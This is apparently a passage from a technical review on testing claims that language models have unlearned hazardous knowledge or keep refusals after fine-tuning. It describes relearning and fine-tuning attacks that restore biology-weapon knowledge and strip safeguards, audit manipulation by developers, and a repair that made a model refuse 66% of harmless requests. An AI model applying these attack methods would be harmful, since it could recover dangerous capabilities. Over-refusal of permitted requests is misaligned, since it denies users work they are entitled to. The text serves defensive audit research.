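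A retrained model is rarely available for a large language model. Deeb and Roger point out that without one, nobody can tell whether recovery in 100 steps is fast or slow. A developer can also improve the score without removing anything by using a method that makes all fine-tuning slower.

### Splitting the facts

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the original model's weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if

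I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the unlearned weights would look the same apart from random variation.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they test it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that are independent, so that knowing all the others doesn't help anyone guess the remaining one.
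2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Divide them at random into a training set, T, and a held-out set, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V, so if accuracy on V rises well above chance, the model must still have held those facts.

The design resembles a one-run canary audit, in which coin tosses decide which canaries go into the training data and an adversary can beat chance only by getting information out of the model. In this test, a random draw decides which facts the adversary sees, and the model is the only source for the others. However, the original model had learned all the facts, so the test has no equivalent of the canaries left out of training, which show how often the adversary succeeds by luck.

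Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set. The facts to be unlearned were dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They did two runs with different held-out facts, each using 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. Whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning.

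That figure is a ratio of raw scores, and guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or about 79% of the original's margin over guessing. They also chose the best of six learning rates and the best of six passes using the same questions that produced the final score, which inflates the attack's result. With 314 questions per result, this probably added a few points at most, far too little to explain a return almost to the original level.

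The researchers also tested the attack on a model whose unlearning was designed to fail. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays raised it back to 83%. The attack could still miss knowledge if each fact is hidden in a separate place, so a low score on V doesn't prove removal.

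When the model had learned the invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not far above guessing. The same methods had failed on facts from the original training. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove, so an audit that uses planted facts as canaries could make an unlearning method look much better than it is.

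### Newer methods under the same test

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the split-fact test on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts for RMU and for their best-performing combination of methods, which includes their own, called MCU:

| Facts | Original model | RMU, unlearned | RMU, after fine-tuning | MCU combination, unlearned | MCU combination, after fine-tuning |
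|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

The combination also kept the model's MMLU score within 1.3 points of the original, whereas RMU lowered it by between 8 and 20 points.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a model's internal activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Most unlearning methods mainly change the model along the few directions with the most variation, which many texts share. Fine-tuning on related facts quickly reverses those changes. If σ² is the variance along a direction and n is the number of fine-tuning steps, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses is roughly

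1 − e^(−cσ²n)

where c is a constant. MCU leaves the main directions out of the unlearning calculation, so that the changes fall on the others. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

On its own, this formula implies that MCU delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker can never fully restore the minor directions, because related texts give too inconsistent a signal along them. An auditor should check this claim with a much larger budget before accepting that the knowledge is gone.

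The experiment also lacks a comparison model that never learned the facts, so it's unclear whether 31.6% on cybersecurity reflects remaining knowledge or better guessing. Scores well below chance are also suspicious, because the model may still recognise the right answer and avoid it. One variant of the method scored 16.6% on biology, where random guessing would score about 25%, and fine-tuning raised it to 35.4%. However, a small test or a preference for one answer letter could also produce a score that low.

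### Filtering the data before training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge instead of removing it afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

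They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. Two passes through the documents took 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that developers add after training, which attackers can usually undo within several hundred steps.

This is a large improvement, but the amount of fine-tuning is still small for a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think getting good training data may be the real obstacle, since WMDP and its document collections cost over 200,000 dollars to make. Filtering may offer much less protection where suitable data is easy to get. For example, the filtered protein models described earlier regained their lost performance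 for about 80 dollars of computing.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using hazardous information supplied in a prompt, with or without fine-tuning. It also seems less useful against general tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents.

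In one of their failed experiments, scores also rose without any recovered knowledge. They trained some models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. The false texts couldn't have taught the right answers, so the models had probably picked up clues about how such questions work.

### Resistance and collapse

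Some of the models that Ataee and Triantafillou attacked regained little because unlearning had badly damaged them. Their evaluation framework, TRIAGE, checks for such damage by comparing the model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the material to forget, related material to keep, and general text. For each kind, it averages the squared gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight.

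After RMU, the values changed by about 7% on the hazardous texts and 0.2% on general text. After gradient ascent they changed by 4% and 15%, so the damage was greater outside the target than on it. The relearning results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this:

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, after relearning | General knowledge, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
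| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4% | 24.8% | 25.3% |

The last column shows that gradient ascent caused a collapse, although the method looks perfectly resistant in the other columns. An ordinary test of general knowledge would have been enough to expose this collapse. TRIAGE is most useful when damage is limited to related subjects, because a general test may miss it.

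A small recovery can also mean that the method had removed little to begin with, which is why DPO regained only 5.7 points in biology. On the larger Qwen3-32B, most methods barely changed the scores, as did the relearning that followed. An auditor should therefore report the scores before and after the attack, not just the gain.

Collapse doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. Gradient ascent caused another model, Zephyr-7B, to collapse, but relearning still raised its WMDP accuracy by 16.5 points on average. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's other abilities fell to chance, yet accuracy on held-out facts was still high after fine-tuning. An auditor should treat a collapsed model as failing the usefulness condition and draw no conclusion about what it still contains.

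### The language of the question

Sometimes an auditor can find retained knowledge without any fine-tuning. The model that forgot invented facts in English but failed in Hindi script was one of several that Lizzo and Heck tested, and unlearning in Hindi gave a more striking result. The table gives the TOFU p-values for Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 is a pass:

| Language of the questions | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
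|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Roman letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

The failure in Hindi script after unlearning in English is fairly weak evidence by itself, since 0.040 isn't far from the threshold. The evidence in the other direction is much stronger, because after unlearning in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi but clearly failed in all three European languages.

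Poor translation probably doesn't explain this, because bilingual reviewers approved at least 93% of the sampled questions in every language. In another experiment, removing the part of the weights that the languages shared caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

This evidence comes from fictitious facts and a single unlearning method, so hazardous knowledge from the original training may behave differently. But an attacker can easily translate a question, so the audit should include other languages and scripts unless the claim is explicitly limited to English.

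### A worked audit

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer claims that an unlearned model retains no more hazardous-biology facts from a given list than a model that was never trained on them.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | After the same attack, the unlearned model's expected accuracy on held-out facts is at most 5 points above the control's |
| Control model | Same size and design, trained on the same data without the documents that contain the facts |
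| Facts | 1,200 independent facts with four options each: 200 for choosing the attack and 1,000 for the test |
| Runs | Ten, each with its own 100 facts, of which a random 50 are for fine-tuning and 50 are held out |
| Budget | 60 steps per run, with six settings tried beforehand on the 200 spare facts |
| Test statistic | t = (mean difference − 5) / (standard deviation of the differences / √10) |
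| Decision rule | Reject the claim if t is above 1.83, which gives a Type I error of 5% |

The 5-point margin allows for harmless differences between two separately trained models. No two runs share a fact, so the auditor can treat the ten differences as independent results for this pair of models. Fine-tuning on only 50 facts makes the attack weaker than it could be, but 50 documents were enough to undo RMU.

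The auditor also sets two conditions in advance. The unlearned model must still do well on general knowledge, and the attack must succeed on a model known to retain the facts but suppress them. If either condition fails, the audit can't count as a pass.

Averaged over the ten runs, the results are:

| Steps | Held-out facts, unlearned model | Held-out facts, control | Fine-tuning facts, unlearned model | Fine-tuning facts, control |
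|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| 10 | 41% | 27% | 58% | 34% |
| 30 | 46% | 30% | 85% | 62% |
| 60 | 47% | 31% | 97% | 93% |

On the held-out facts, the final difference is 16 points. If the differences have a standard deviation of 9 points, t = (16 − 5)/(9/√10), or about 3.9, and the auditor rejects the claim. The 95% lower bound on the difference is about 10.8 points.

The last two columns show an ordinary relearning test. The unlearned model gets 58% of these facts right after 10 steps, while the control needs about 27 steps to do as well. By step 60 both models get nearly all of them right, so they differ in how fast they learn the facts but hardly at all in their final scores.

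If the average difference on held-out facts had instead been 4 points, the lower and upper 95% bounds would be about −1 and 9, and the auditor could neither reject nor confirm the claim. To have an 80% chance of showing that a model with no retained knowledge is within the margin, the auditor would need about 22 runs and 2,200 test facts.

### How far the control can replace a neighbouring dataset

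In the capability audit, the control model serves the same purpose as the models a privacy auditor trains on the neighbouring dataset, which omits the example. The control model's accuracy on held-out facts rises from 25% to 31%, which shows how much the attack improves guessing. How fast it learns the fine-tuning facts shows how quickly a model can learn them without already knowing them. The auditor looks for recovery beyond these two baselines.

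The comparison is harder to interpret than in a privacy audit because the unlearned model and the control differ in more than their knowledge of the facts. An unlearning method that slows down fine-tuning in general could make the unlearned model lag behind the control even if it still holds every fact. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and recovered the knowledge by searching more widely for effective training settings. An auditor could also teach both models unrelated invented facts. If the unlearned model learns those more slowly too, its slow recovery is only weak evidence of forgetting.

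There is also no equivalent of ε, so auditors can't use a gap of 16 points, or recovery in 10 steps instead of 27, to calculate what a different attack would recover. The worked audit refutes the claim about the listed facts, but it can't measure how much other hazardous knowledge remains.

Finding a control is also a practical problem. A privacy auditor can create two groups to compare by adding canaries at random, but facts planted by fine-tuning may be too easy to remove to make a good test of unlearning. One solution is to apply the unlearning method to the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues released, and to compare the result with a control, one of their filtered models that has the same design.

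The split-fact design also requires that knowing some of the facts doesn't help anyone guess the others, but many dangerous capabilities are skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. Even with perfect randomisation, a rise in scores on held-out problems could then reflect either recovered ability or new learning. A control model that learned from the same practice problems could show how much of the rise is new learning. If no such model exists, the auditor can only test an upper limit on what the model can do after a stated amount of training.

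## Testing whether refusals survive fine-tuning

A defence called TAR seemed to show that developers could protect the safeguards in open-weight models against fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested TAR against up to 28 adversaries and reported that the safeguards withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

TAR worked best at suppressing dangerous knowledge. After 26 different attacks, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions averaged 35% for a model with TAR and 65% for one that had undergone RMU unlearning. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR, compared with 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training.

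### What happened when outsiders repeated the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined RepNoise and the knowledge version of TAR. RepNoise is a refusal defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

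The original RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. The most successful run of each attack raised biology accuracy above 60%, close to the level before unlearning.

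Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues used standard training software instead of the defenders' own. TAR seemed to work partly by making the first few training steps unstable. Settings that kept training stable consistently restored most of the lost accuracy. An early version of TAR scored above 45% without fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

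Averaging the results also hid a weakness in TAR. The developers' own tests showed that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the defence, but only two of the 28 adversaries used LoRA, so they barely affected the average.

Qi and colleagues advise developers to limit their claims to a well-defined threat model, a stated set of things the attacker may do. They compare this to the ratings for safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though nobody thinks the safe is unbreakable.

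By 2026, the evidence against the original broad claim was strong. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. Kuo and colleagues found that simple attacks work against both TAR and SEAM, a newer defence that tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Data filtering has lasted longer in some tests, but it targets knowledge instead of refusals.

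### A standard set of attacks

TamperBench replaces each developer's own choice of attacks with a common set of nine. It tests 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples: two do so directly, one uses French translations, and three combine the examples with special wording in the prompt. Two more fine-tune it on ordinary text from books. The last optimises soft tokens without changing the weights.

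For each model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps (up to 1,024). The soft-token attack needed too much compute to search this way, so it used one fixed configuration.

A language model then graded the answers with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and an answer that complies scores higher if it is specific and convincing. Of the 40 trials, TamperBench considers only those that lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value, and reports the highest average score among them.

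Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. TAR lowered Llama 3's worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from about 45% to 18% before any attack. A smaller experiment suggests that larger models are no more resistant, since Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93 after harmful LoRA fine-tuning.

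StrongREJECT measures a model's ability to give harmful answers as well as its willingness, so a low score doesn't always mean that refusals survived. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the largest in the main comparison averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were worse. An auditor testing a claim about refusals should therefore count refusals separately. Undefended Llama 3 refused only about 10% of requests after malicious attacks, far below any minimum rate a developer would want to promise.

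Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. When the researchers tuned the Booster defence against this attack, the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same tuning only lowered another model's score to 0.41, and no defence in that experiment kept the score below 0.82 against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning. A developer could perhaps defend a narrow claim about Qwen3-8B and the weak attack, but that claim would not cover an attacker who trains for longer.

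### Why the usefulness limit belongs in the null hypothesis

Without the usefulness limit, the setting that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%, so an attacker would gain little from the resulting model.

The auditor could discard such models after the attack, but then the result would depend on a choice made with the results in view. When TamperBench's developers relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, the scores of two Qwen3 models jumped. It is better to write the limit into the claim. Let θ be the released model, A(θ) the model after attack A, u its usefulness and r its refusal rate. For a 95% floor on refusals, the null hypothesis is

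H₀: for every permitted attack A with u(A(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × u(θ), E[r(A(θ))] ≥ 95%

To refute this, the auditor has to show that, under the same attack, refusals fall below 95% and usefulness stays above the limit. Each part needs its own test at the 5% level. No correction for running two tests is needed, because the auditor rejects the claim only if both succeed.

Testing whether the attacked model is still useful can require a lot of data. TamperBench used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. If the released model's true accuracy is 45%, the limit is 40.5%, and the attacked model would have to score about 43.9% on those questions for an auditor to be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above the limit. With ten times as many questions, 41.6% would be enough.

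The allowed loss also has to be measured from the right model. TamperBench measures it from the model as released. For TAR, that model scores 18%, so an attack can reduce the score by only about ten questions out of 560. This limit excludes many attacks and makes a damaged model look more resistant, which is another reason to require that the released model be nearly as useful as the original.

MMLU-Pro is a reasonable measure of general usefulness. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro scores showed no correlation with scores on a test of biology research skills, so an auditor checking a claim about biological requests should measure usefulness in biology directly.

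### What the highest score in a search means

TamperBench picks the most harmful of 40 trials and reports the score from that same trial. On average, this score overestimates how harmful the chosen settings are, because chance has usually helped raise the score of the trial that gets picked.

Suppose 40 attack settings all leave a model with a true failure rate of 5%, and the auditor tests each on 300 prompts. If the errors are independent, the highest observed rate will be about 8% on average.

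The highest score can also underestimate the worst case, because the search covers only 40 of an enormous number of settings and a better attacker may find something worse. The reported maximum therefore contains two errors in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the score alone which is larger.

The winning model's result can reflect luck in the prompts or in the training run. If the model happened to do badly on those particular prompts, the excess will disappear on new ones. But a lucky training run produces a model that the attacker can keep. If the claim covers an attacker who may run 40 trials and keep the best, the auditor should also keep the best model and measure it on new prompts. If the claim concerns the average over an attack's randomness, the auditor must also repeat the winning settings with new random seeds. Either procedure makes the final test valid without the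 corrections described earlier for testing many attacks.

This kind of luck can't explain TamperBench's main finding. With 300 test prompts, choosing the maximum would add only about 0.07 to the score, even if the scores had the largest possible spread and the errors were independent across all the settings for one model. A worst-case score of 0.74 would still be about 0.67 after correction. Luck matters much more when a defence seems to miss its target by two or three points.

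### Checking a defence against a matched control

An October 2026 experiment shows how to test whether a defence works for the reason its developers give. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on up to 100 harmful examples, then copied each original model's internal state into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time. Copying restored refusals from a certain depth onwards, which suggested that developers could protect a model by freezing all the layers up to that depth.

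To test this, they ran the attack again with those layers frozen and let the attacker train the rest. They compared the result with a matched control in which they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The null hypothesis for this comparison is that the position of the frozen layers makes no difference. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, with the range over the runs where the attack worked:

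| Model and harmful examples | No defence | Chosen layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 | 0% to 5% | 91% to 96% | 16% to 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 | 10% to 18% | 95% to 98% | 30% to 50% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 10 | 5% to 13% | 85% to 93% | 80% to 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 0% | 0% to 1% | 0% |

For Yi, the control did nearly as well as freezing the chosen layers, so most of the protection may have come from giving the attacker fewer weights to train. For Llama and OLMo, the choice of layers did help when there were few harmful examples. But with 100 examples, freezing the chosen layers failed on all six models. In Llama, the depth at which copying restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, above the frozen layers.

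Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the two strongest directions of change from the fine-tuned weights. It restored refusal rates to 76–100% on four models. On Llama, training for eight passes through the data instead of three cut the repaired refusal rate to about a third of its original level. An adaptive attacker who knew about the repair and spread the changes over more directions reduced the rate to zero.

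A high refusal rate can also mean that the repair has made the model refuse harmless requests too. In one experiment, a different repair brought refusals of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of harmless requests, while the original model had refused none.

Finally, Lee and colleagues built a detector to warn when the two-direction repair would fail. They set its threshold using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, so that it would raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The detector flagged 3 of 14 failures, an estimated power of 21% (95% interval 5% to 51%). All three came from the adaptive attacker who had spread out the changes, and ten of the eleven failures the detector missed were ordinary attacks. An auditor who knew only the 5% false alarm rate might be far too confident that the repair would work when the detector raised no alarm.

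### Measuring refusals throughout training

Most tests compare a model before and after an attack. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead measured 11 models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model whose refusals last 400 steps is more resistant than one whose refusals fail at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

At step t, they multiply safety by capability and then integrate over the run:

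TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The published values are on a scale from 0 to 1, so this "tamper resistance integral" is in effect an average over the run. Safety is the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, which measures knowledge, but an auditor could use the refusal rate instead. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a safe but useless model from scoring well. TAR came last for this reason, with average safety of 0.917 but average capability of only 0.144.

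The integral is less suitable for deciding whether a claim is true. A safety of 0.9 with a capability of 0.4 gives the same product as a safety of 0.45 with a capability of 0.8, although the second model is much more dangerous. Small differences in the scores also mean little, because each test had only 100 questions. For example, Llama with one of the defences scored 0.321, and an undefended model from the same family scored 0.316.

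An attacker can also stop training whenever the model is most useful to them. If a developer claims that the refusal rate stays above 95% for up to 500 steps, a fall to 60% at step 200 refutes the claim, even if the rate recovers by step 500. Dahlgren and Muhamed measured temporary recoveries of this kind. For an audit, the most useful number is probably the earliest step at which the refusal rate falls below the claimed floor while the model is still useful. The auditor should confirm that step on new prompts and seeds, since checking many points in a run makes it more likely that one will fall below the floor by chance.

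### Claims about ordinary customers

Many developers will instead want to claim that customers who adapt a model for normal work won't accidentally remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues call this an average-case safety problem, as opposed to the worst-case problem of stopping any attacker. They consider progress on the average-case problem useful, as long as developers say which of the two they mean.

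A test that fine-tunes a model on harmless data doesn't necessarily measure the average case. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness to answer harmful questions. But of the two sets of examples used, one gave the model a new persona, and researchers had selected the other for its effect on safeguards. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning gave Llama 3 an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 for malicious attacks. That search also chose the settings that did the most harm, so 0.35 is closer to what an unlucky customer would get than a typical one.

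A claim about customers needs a distribution of fine-tuning jobs, which should include their data, settings and mistakes. The null hypothesis might be

H₀: at most 5% of customers' fine-tuning jobs lower the refusal rate below 95%

If the claim is that at most 5% of fine-tuning jobs push a model's refusal rate below the floor, one bad job doesn't refute it. The auditor has to draw jobs at random and count each job as one observation, however many prompts the resulting model answers. With 60 jobs, the auditor could reject the claim if seven or more fell below the floor. This rule would reject the claim about 3% of the time if the true share were 5%, and about 82% of the time if it were 15%. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 5%, the developer would need 59 jobs without a failure.

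The 28 adversaries in the TAR study weren't a random sample of attackers or customers, so their average result doesn't estimate what a typical user would experience. It doesn't measure the worst case either.

A defence that fails against attackers may still be useful to customers. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for an ordinary task on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful. Without protection, the model then refused at most 10% of harmful requests. Freezing the chosen layers kept the refusal rate between 74% and 92%, and the model still learned its task. When 15% of the examples were harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%, so the developer would have to state how much harmful data the claim allows.

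A company that sells fine-tuning could sample from its own records, with its customers' permission. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records and can only guess how people will fine-tune it. Even a good sample covers only past customers, and future customers may use different data.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Auditors usually need software, called a judge, to grade thousands of answers, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. TamperBench's main judge gave the undefended Llama 3 and a version with a defence called CRL the same average harmfulness score after malicious attacks, 0.85. A smaller judge gave the undefended model 0.76 and the CRL version 0.70, which makes the defence look slightly helpful.

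Lee and colleagues compared a list of refusal phrases with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The two methods gave different results on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92% of these cases, the answer contained no phrase from the list but Llama-Guard classified it as safe. Some of the models with frozen layers, for example, repeated a harmful request and added that it was illegal. Such an answer gives an attacker nothing useful, so whoever makes the claim has to specify whether it counts as a refusal.

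Even with a clear definition, a small error rate can ruin the test. Suppose a developer claims that a model fails to refuse at most 5% of harmful requests. The judge wrongly flags 3% of refusals as failures and misses 10% of real failures. If π is the true failure rate, the judge will flag a share

q = 0.90π + 0.03(1 − π)

of the answers. At a true failure rate of 5%, q is 7.35%. With 1,000 prompts, an auditor who trusted the judge would reject the claim at 63 or more flags, which should happen less than 5% of the time. With this judge it happens about 91% of the time. The auditor would reject the claim about 19% of the time even if the model's true failure rate were only 3%.

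Epidemiologists correct for the same problem in medical tests by solving the equation for the true rate:

π = (q − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.10)

If the judge flags 80 of 1,000 answers, the corrected failure rate is 0.05/0.87, or about 5.7%. The uncorrected 8% would have refuted the claim, but 5.7% is too close to 5% to do so.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. If people estimate them by checking 200 refusals and 100 real failures, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 2.5% to 9.0%. Uncertainty about the 3% false-positive rate accounts for more than half of the variance, so labelling more refusals by hand would narrow the interval more than sending the model more prompts. The labelled answers should come from the attacked model, because fine-tuning can change its style and therefore the mistakes the judge makes.

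The correction is almost useless when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, this judge will raise about 30 false alarms for every real failure. People should then read every flagged answer and count only the failures they confirm. If they never confirm a false alarm, their count may leave out some failures but won't exceed the true number, so the auditor can still use it to refute a claim without raising the Type I error.

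## Audits when the developer and the auditor do not trust each other

A hypothesis test is valid only if the developer did not tailor the model to the auditor's questions. Suppose a model is right only 30% of the time. If the developer settled on the model before seeing 1,000 test questions, the model has practically no chance of getting 99% of them right. If the developer saw the questions first, it could easily tailor the model to reach that score, and the auditor's p-value would be meaningless.

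*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a developer who sees the audit data in advance can manipulate an audit even when it uses cryptographic certificates. These certificates use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a model passes a test without revealing the model. In one case, a model scored over 99% on audit data that the developer had already seen and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proof was valid, but it covered only the audit data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not expose the manipulation. Most of the experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks are preliminary.

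Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data. One of the nine certifies differential privacy. It proves that the developer ran DP-SGD correctly, but not that each person contributed only one record, which the calculation of ε assumes.

For accuracy, the solution is to change the order of events. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the model without revealing it, and only then does the auditor draw the test data. If the developer claims an error rate of at most t, the auditor accepts when the observed rate is at most t + d. The chance of rejecting a true claim, or of accepting a model whose true error rate is above t + 2d, is then at most

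2e^(−2nd²)

where n is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples and d = 2 percentage points, this is below 0.1%. For a claimed error rate of 5%, the auditor would accept up to 7% and could rule out anything above 9%.

Safety auditors rarely have 10,000 suitable questions. With the 868 screened biology questions from earlier and a 5% limit on each kind of mistake, the margin 2d is about 9 points. If the developer has seen these questions, the auditor also needs new ones for the next audit.

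### What weights and training records can prove

A claim that data has been removed also concerns how the developer made the model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an auditor can't determine from the final weights whether such a claim is true. Each training step averages over a small batch of examples, and different batches can change the weights in almost the same way. The same weights could therefore have come from a dataset with or without a given person's record. A developer could leave the model untouched and say it was already the unlearned version.

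Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check which algorithm the developer ran. The auditor can ask for a training log of the intermediate weights and the data used at each step, then repeat the steps.

However, even a genuine log can mislead an auditor. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest developer can retrain a model without the deleted data and still preserve information about it, by using the deleted data to choose which remaining examples to train on. Their methods also defeat a check in which data owners plant marked examples, request their deletion and test whether the marks still affect the model.

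Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, are more optimistic about catching developers who falsify a log afterwards. Repeating a training step on different hardware never gives exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. But existing forgeries often left mismatches several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so an auditor who has the log can detect them by setting the tolerance at the noise level.

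Checking each step in a training log doesn't help against a developer who retrained on selected data, since every step is correct. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using publicly verifiable randomness to choose the batches, so that the developer can't. Random batches may still contain a retained example that affects the model almost exactly as the deleted one did, so the developer would also have to prove how similar the effects are and flag suspicious examples.

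Auditors can save effort by checking a random sample of steps. If 100 of 10,000 steps are false, and repeating a false step always exposes it, 299 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one step is false, the same number of checks have about a 3% chance of finding it.

### How an audit can leak other people's data

An auditor who only queries the model avoids handling training logs, but may learn who else is in the training data. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) proves this for a dishonest developer and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious. The developer carries out only a share η of the required unlearning update. The auditor knows the forget set, can train comparison models on similar data, and sends a limited number of queries. The model returns probabilities with random noise, and the auditor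 never sees the weights.

The proof compares two abilities. One is the audit's power to catch the incomplete update. The other is the auditor's advantage β in guessing whether a certain retained example was in the training data, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For convex models,

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (power − Type I error) − error terms

The error terms vanish as the training set grows, if the number of queries and the noise stay fixed. The factor κ is

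κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) × (size of the retained example's effect / size of the forget set's effect)

where ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two effects on the model align. The reason for the trade-off is fairly intuitive. A query that is sensitive to the deleted data is also sensitive to retained data that affects the model in a similar way. To avoid such queries, the auditor would have to know the retained data already.

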